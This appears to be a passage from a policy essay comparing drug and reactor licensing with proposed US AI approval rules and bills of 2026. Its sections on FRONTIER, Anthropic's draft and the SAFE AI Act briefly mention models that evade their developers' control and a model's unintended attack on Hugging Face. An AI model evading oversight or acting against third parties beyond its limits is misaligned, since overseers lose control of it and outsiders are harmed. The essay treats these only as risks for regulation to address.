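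No one has data on AI risk comparable to the disease data behind the drug calculation. An official who puts the risk at one in 1,000 and another who puts it at one in ten million would reach opposite decisions, and current evidence couldn't settle which was right. Refusing a model might also cause irreversible losses, for example if a less careful developer then released something worse, or if the model would have helped stop a pandemic. Those losses belong in c₂, even if they are harder to picture.

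### The hole at Davis-Besse

Regulators can also be too lenient. In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the nozzles that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC wanted the plants most at risk of similar cracks to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, asked to wait until its refuelling shutdown in spring 2002. The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002.

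Workers examining the reactor's lid found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the water, which was at about 150 times atmospheric pressure when the reactor ran. The NRC later estimated that the chance of core damage in the year before the shutdown had been about six in 1,000, or 60 times its benchmark.

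FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary accepted $28 million in penalties because employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections. But the NRC's own inspector general also blamed the agency. He concluded that the decision was strongly influenced by a wish to limit the company's costs, and that the staff had in effect required absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. The NRC's chairman disputed this. If the inspector general was right, the staff had reversed the legal test, under which a lack of reasonable assurance should have been enough to close a plant.

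After a licence is granted, the visible harm from caution falls on the company, its workers and its customers, so the regulator may be too slow to act, even if it was too strict about granting the licence. An AI regulator would face the same pressure once hospitals and banks relied on a model.

### What the testing buys

Defenders of approval regulation think the evidence is worth its cost. The history of drug regulation supports Carpenter and Ezell's point that a veto makes firms test more. After 1962 the FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved before companies had to show that their products worked. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, or about 30 percent. Companies had sold these products for years without discovering, or at least without disclosing, that they didn't work.

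The AI Now Institute adds that review produces knowledge the public can use. The FDA analyzes a company's data itself, sometimes disagrees with the company, and publishes much of what it finds. In red-teaming, by contrast, the AI developer usually chooses what to look for and how to score it.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen from over 40 before the 1962 law to about 16 afterwards, and he thought patients had lost more than they gained. Others replied that the decline had begun before the law and had also happened in other countries. The law probably reduced the number of new drugs, though by less than the raw figures suggest, and some of the drugs it kept out would have been useless.

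AI developers already test their models even though no regulator can veto a release, so a licence would add less than the 1962 law did. It could still give developers a reason to allow more time for testing, because they would need a favourable decision. Apollo had three days with Astra, which wasn't enough to support a conclusion.

### Capture, big companies and politics

Critics doubt that a real agency would behave like the one in the models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicts that a vetting regime for AI would come under the industry's influence and that politicians would use it to punish companies they dislike.

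Regulatory capture is a serious risk, and AI Now, which wants stronger regulation, agrees. It cites an estimate that company fees fund 65 percent of the FDA's work, though that figure is closer to the share for the drug programme than for the whole agency. The FDA collected $1.458 billion in prescription drug fees in fiscal 2025. It negotiates with the industry over how it will use the money and reports back on whether it met its deadlines. Scott Gottlieb joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation as FDA commissioner. An AI regulator might have a further conflict of interest, because it could need to rent computers for its tests from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which also sell AI products. Congress could fund the regulator from taxes instead of company fees, but a hostile Congress could then leave it without enough money to do its work.

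Thierer and Chilson also argue that licensing favours large companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand long delays. Data from Mulcahy and colleagues partly support this. In 2019 the 20 biggest drug developers in their sample accounted for 80.8 percent of the months patients spent in trials, and smaller companies paid about 38 percent more for each of those months. That doesn't show that the FDA caused the concentration, because large trials cost less per patient under any rules.

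Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a licence that covered only those models would exclude few start-ups directly. Most start-ups build on somebody else's model and would need a licence only if Congress defined the covered models too broadly. The heaviest burden would fall on developers who publish their weights, since they can't promise to withdraw a model later. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work better in an industry with few firms, because the regulator can watch them all. However, having few firms does little for customers who want lower prices.

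In 2011 the FDA was ready to let girls of any age buy the morning-after pill Plan B without a prescription, but the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled it. In 2013 a federal judge found her decision politically motivated and ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions. The court could do this because the agency had a written standard and a record of its reasons. Cato concedes that the FDA's process is more predictable than the White House's informal vetting of AI models in 2026. Formal independence gives a regulator only limited protection from politics, as when President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

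### Whether a licence would censor speech

A prior restraint is a government measure that stops speech before anyone hears it, and American courts rarely allow one. Thierer and Chilson think that requiring approval for a tool that produces text would probably qualify. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) strengthens their objection. In that case, the Supreme Court allowed states to license films only if the censor carried the burden of proof and a court could review a refusal promptly, whereas a proof-of-safety rule puts the burden on the applicant.

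The government would answer that it was regulating what a model can do, such as break into computers, and not the opinions it expresses. That argument would be more convincing for a licence limited to severe physical or cyber harm than for one that covered misinformation or offensive answers. It would be harder to make for published weights. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the licensing rules for exporting encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the court could decide it. An AI licensing law would probably face court challenges for its first years.

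### Reviews that last longer than the models

Thierer and Chilson point out that AI models often come and go in 10 to 15 months. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at METR, introduced a way to measure how quickly models improve. They estimated each model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. They found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026 METR reported that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon of the best models would grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) during a review lasting t months.

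| Length of review | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth at the older rate of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (FDA priority review) | 3 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 months (FDA standard review) | 7 times | 2.7 times |
| 18 months (limit for new reactors) | 32 times | 6 times |
| 42 months (NuScale's safety review) | About 3,250 times | 64 times |

The largest figure is too uncertain to serve as a forecast. The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR estimates the time people need for each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent. The horizons are much less certain. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's with data on work inside two AI companies, at an 80 percent success rate. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's real horizon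 and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's had grown far more slowly than the trend. But even at the older rate, a model released after 18 months in review would be well behind the best ones in the laboratory.

A slow review wouldn't make the model itself more dangerous, although people might find better tools to use with it. The larger problem is that developers would keep using newer models internally while the public, including the people who defend hospitals against hackers, waited for older ones. A licence required only for release would widen this gap between developers and the public.

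But AI reviews needn't take as long as drug reviews. A phase 3 trial lasts years because patients take years to get better or worse, while a developer can run thousands of evaluations in a week. Testing whether a model helps amateurs in a laboratory would take months, and a regulator might reserve such trials for models that had clearly improved at biology. For other models, the slowest part would probably be writing the standards. The NRC has been working on new limits for fuel cladding for more than a decade.

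## What AI bills and orders have taken from the two regimes

By early December 2026, members of Congress had written several bills that would let the government stop a frontier model, but none had passed. No federal law requires anyone to evaluate a model's risks before release, according to the summary of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal the advocacy group published on 4 December. Bills still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

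Most of the bills copy the power to refuse approval from drug and reactor law. The standard that applicants must meet is harder to copy, and the bills tend either to leave it to a future regulator or to define only the harm they are meant to prevent.

### Voluntary reviews with consequences

The White House acted before Congress did. In June 2026, weeks after Hassett spoke of models "proven safe", President Trump issued an executive order that set up voluntary reviews (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). In it, he disclaimed any intention to create a licensing requirement. The order's binding instructions were for federal agencies, which had to strengthen the government's own computer defences. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* describes a clearinghouse through which agencies would coordinate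 finding and fixing software flaws, in voluntary collaboration with AI developers.

Other events of 2026 made the arrangement look less voluntary. Export controls took Anthropic's Claude Fable offline for a time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came out late. The administration drew up a framework for testing models but did not publish it, and in September it concluded an accord on frontier AI. At the start of December the SI Force, a White House body, gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

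The Cato Institute argues that the reviews amount to licensing without a published standard. The administration says they are voluntary and that no licence exists.

Cato is right about the standard. A developer that can't read the framework can't know in advance whether its model will pass, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats two companies alike. The administration may have good reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them, but it could still publish the pass mark. The NRC publishes its requirement that a nuclear plant be able to repel an attacking force, keeps many details of that force secret, and gives plant owners the details they need to meet the requirement.

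Whether this is licensing is more debatable. The June order doesn't forbid developers from releasing a model without a review. But export controls are already a licensing system, under which a company may need the government's permission to send technology abroad or share it with foreign nationals at home. A developer that has seen a competitor's model go offline probably won't decline a voluntary review. Hashim and colleagues, who want stronger rules than Cato does, also describe the administration's approach as, in effect, approval before release.

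"Informal licensing" therefore seems a fair description, and the informality is bad for both safety and business. The government never has to find that a model is safe. It can drop a demand without explaining why, and a developer that complies with a request has no formal decision to appeal.

The deadline for hiring auditors doesn't solve this. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety policy, but needs a standard to judge whether the policy is good enough.

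### Disclosure and access

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system until they had given the Department of Energy the information needed to evaluate it, including its weights, architecture and training data. The department would look for dangers such as loss of control and use in weapons. Within 360 days, it would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight, which could include licensing.

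A developer that handed over everything would have met the condition, even if the results were alarming. So although the bill is written as a ban on unapproved release, in substance it only requires disclosure. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the bill as a welcome first step, but one that unfortunately would not require developers to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally.

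This bill is more modest than the later ones, and perhaps more realistic. It would have Congress gather evidence before choosing a standard. But the choice of agency is odd in one respect, because the Energy Department could end up with a conflict like the one that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. A predecessor of the department took over the commission's work of promoting nuclear power, and the department now supports AI research too.

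Senator Mark Warner's bill would give the government access to a model 45 days before release, compared with the three days Apollo had with Astra. The public wouldn't be left with much weaker models, because at METR's latest doubling rate, the best models' time horizons would grow by only about a third in 45 days. But this access would amount to approval regulation only if the government could also act on what it found.

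Before either bill was introduced, a Senate bill in the previous U.S. Congress proposed a dedicated AI regulator, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power.

### The FRONTIER Act's two tests

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a much more detailed bill, the *FRONTIER Act*. The House referred it to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026), and it has not become law.

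The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put its heaviest duties on the largest companies. These companies develop models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, over the previous three years, have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, to report at least every six months on whether the company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in both its products and its internal use of models.

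Under the bill's definition of that phrase, a developer's safeguards must be good enough that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This answers the question of how safe is safe enough, and it resembles the FDA's balance of benefit and risk. It also shares that balance's weakness when a product endangers people who don't use it.

Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an attack that kills a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 deaths. US agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million when they assess new regulations, so an economist might value the expected loss at $13 billion. A model with hundreds of millions of users could easily be worth more than that, in which case it would pass. An assessor could reject this calculation, but the definition doesn't require that. The NRC would not license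 a reactor with the same risk, however cheap its electricity.

Failing this test would not take a model off the market either. After a bad report, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the assessor would have another seven to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to file its reports. The bill does not list an unacceptable level of risk among the violations that bring a fine, so a developer could apparently fail and go on selling. A bad report would still harm the developer, which would have to publish a redacted copy that customers and victims' lawyers could read.

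The Secretary of Commerce would need an emergency order to stop a model, and the test for that order is different. The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

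These numbers define how severe the harm must be but not how likely. An official who considered a 1 in 10,000 chance material could act against many more models than an official who required a 1 in 10 chance. By contrast, Buhl and colleagues' example of a safety case also set a limit on the yearly chance of harm.

Under the emergency procedure, a provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and lapse after 45 days at most. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to decide and would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. If both sides used all their time, the Secretary would have five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. The final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding.

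If the Secretary missed the deadline, the developer could resume selling the model, and the Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts. This is approval by default, as in the 1938 drug law, but it would apply to a model the government already considered an imminent danger.

The order's scope is better designed. It would cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't escape it by making small changes and renaming the model. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. No other official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route, so export controls couldn't be used on this ground again.

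A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Suing would not suspend the order. Judges showed the NRC similar deference over Oyster Creek, but the NRC had decades of experience and a large technical staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for using a single line in the definitions to create the new under secretary who would carry out most of the law. That official would have 180 days to write rules for safety frameworks, for licensing assessors and for deciding which changes to a model matter. The bill's fees on developers are meant to cover only the cost of registering them.

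The under secretary could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so dangerous models could gradually fall below the threshold and no longer be covered by the law.

### Putting the decision before a judge

Anthropic's draft bill would move the decision to a court. Politico obtained the draft in October 2026, while the company was circulating it confidentially in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with Commerce,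 and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge to block the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from not blocking it. Evaluators would not need a licence, and Commerce could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model.

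A reactor stays closed when the evidence about its safety is unclear, but Anthropic's draft would let a model stay on sale in that case, which is the reverse of a proof-of-safety rule. The NRC's inspector general thought the agency had made much the same mistake at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

One argument for involving a judge first is that an administration that can stop a model by itself could use that power to punish a company it disliked, and Anthropic had already seen its own model go offline. But the FRONTIER Act would also let the developer challenge the decision in court after the government had stopped the model. Stopping the model first is better if the danger is imminent.

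Hashim acknowledges that the draft improves on FRONTIER in how it handles security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic defended the draft as a set of sensible policies. After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

Senate negotiators have considered returning some of the burden of proof to developers. In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a plan to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The "reasonable steps" standard is close to the British duty to reduce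 risk as far as reasonably practicable, and neither sets an upper limit on the remaining risk.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). An inspector could test that ability without knowing how the models fail, much as a reactor's operator tests the control rods.

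### The winter bills

Three stronger bills followed within about two weeks. Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The same day, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed in early December. Targeted News Service reported that Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

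Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the original with Trahan, has not formally joined the new version.

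The MONITOR bill is the closest to drug approval, because a developer would need approval before it could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime. But private verification organizations would do the evaluations, whereas the FDA itself analyses a drug company's data. An official who has to rely on a private assessor's conclusions will find it harder to disagree with them than one who has analysed the data.

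The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, as the unsigned framework from November also proposed. They would test models before both internal and external deployment, which would address the main gap in a rule that applied only at release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Maloy, the only Republican among the three sponsors, said companies should show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

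The draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require developers to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the provision would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The growth limits resemble the requirement that the Detroit reactor approach full power in steps, but its operators could measure power in megawatts, while researchers still disagree about how to measure a model's capability.

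The draft departs from nuclear law on liability. It would make developers pay for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Since 1957, Congress has capped what reactor owners must pay after an accident, because the industry said it could not get enough insurance. A developer that faced the full cost would have more reason to be careful, at least up to the amount that would bankrupt it.

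Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Eighteen months is a short time to write standards, but many frontier models stay on the market for less time than that.

The AI Threat Prevention Act would require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed the systems it covers, and it would ban the most dangerous ones. A ban avoids having to decide what evidence would be enough to show that those systems are safe. Someone would still have to decide which systems to ban, and testers are better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one.

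### Rules without a veto in California and Europe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must publish a report when they release a new model and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws in New York and Illinois. California can fine a company that breaks its own framework but cannot block a release. A developer could therefore comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. SB 53 also uses the harm thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion that later appeared in FRONTIER and in Anthropic's draft.

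The European Union's AI Act goes further. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, and require it to restrict or withdraw a model. But the developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before it puts the model on the market, so the Act is not approval regulation for these models. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice must decide what level of risk is acceptable and stop if a model exceeds it. This resembles a proof-of-safety rule, except that each company sets its own standard and judges whether it has met it.

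### Who would write the standard

The table compares the two older regimes with four of the AI texts. FRONTIER has two rows because its regular assessments and its emergency orders use different tests.

| Text | What triggers review | Who must show what | Standard | Who decides, and by when | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor licensing | A plan to build or run a plant | The owner shows that the public will be protected | Reasonable assurance of adequate protection | The NRC, now within 18 months | Hearing, then court |
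| Drug approval | A plan to sell a new drug | The company shows that the drug is safe and works | Adequate tests of safety and substantial evidence of benefit | The FDA, which aims for 6 or 10 months | Hearing, then court |
| Hawley-Blumenthal (2025) | A plan to deploy an advanced system | The developer discloses how it made the system | None for release | Nobody decides on release, but the Energy Department advises Congress within 360 days | Nothing to appeal |
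| FRONTIER, assessments (July 2026) | At least every six months | An assessor reports on the developer's safeguards | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The assessor gives an opinion but can't stop the model | The developer responds within 14 days |
| FRONTIER, emergency orders (July 2026) | Signs of imminent catastrophic risk | The government shows that the danger exists | Adequate evidence | The commerce secretary, within 45 days of a provisional order | Hearing, then court |
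| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Signs of imminent catastrophic risk | The government shows a court that the danger exists | Foreseeable, imminent risk of specified harms | A federal judge | The judge decides without deferring to the agency |
| SAFE AI Act draft (December 2026) | Internal or external deployment | The model meets federal standards in government tests | For the government to set | The commerce secretary, with most rules starting after 18 months | Sponsors promise due process |

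The July version of FRONTIER comes closest to stating how safe a model must be, but it doesn't connect that standard to the power to stop a model. The bill's emergency orders and Anthropic's draft both describe the catastrophe in numbers but don't set an acceptable probability for it. The SAFE AI Act would connect safety standards to the power to stop a model, but only after the government had written those standards. The coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for this kind of arrangement in its September letter to the Senate, with the government rather than AI companies setting binding standards.

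Leaving the standard to an agency can be reasonable. Congress did so in 1954, when it required adequate protection from reactors but never defined the phrase. The Atomic Energy Commission could set the standard because it employed many of the people who understood reactors best. A new office in the Commerce Department would have to hire AI experts from the companies it regulated, or compete with those companies for them.

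Courts may also defer less to an AI agency than they did to the NRC. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, though Congress can still expressly leave a judgement to the agency. A bill requiring Commerce to block "unacceptably dangerous" models would need to make clear that Commerce decides what is acceptable, or judges might set the standard themselves, case by case.

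Congress could write a numerical limit into the law, such as a maximum yearly chance of a catastrophe, but no developer could currently show that it had met the limit. The NRC adopted its safety goals for reactors only in 1986, 32 years after the Atomic Energy Act and 11 years after the first full risk assessment of a nuclear plant.
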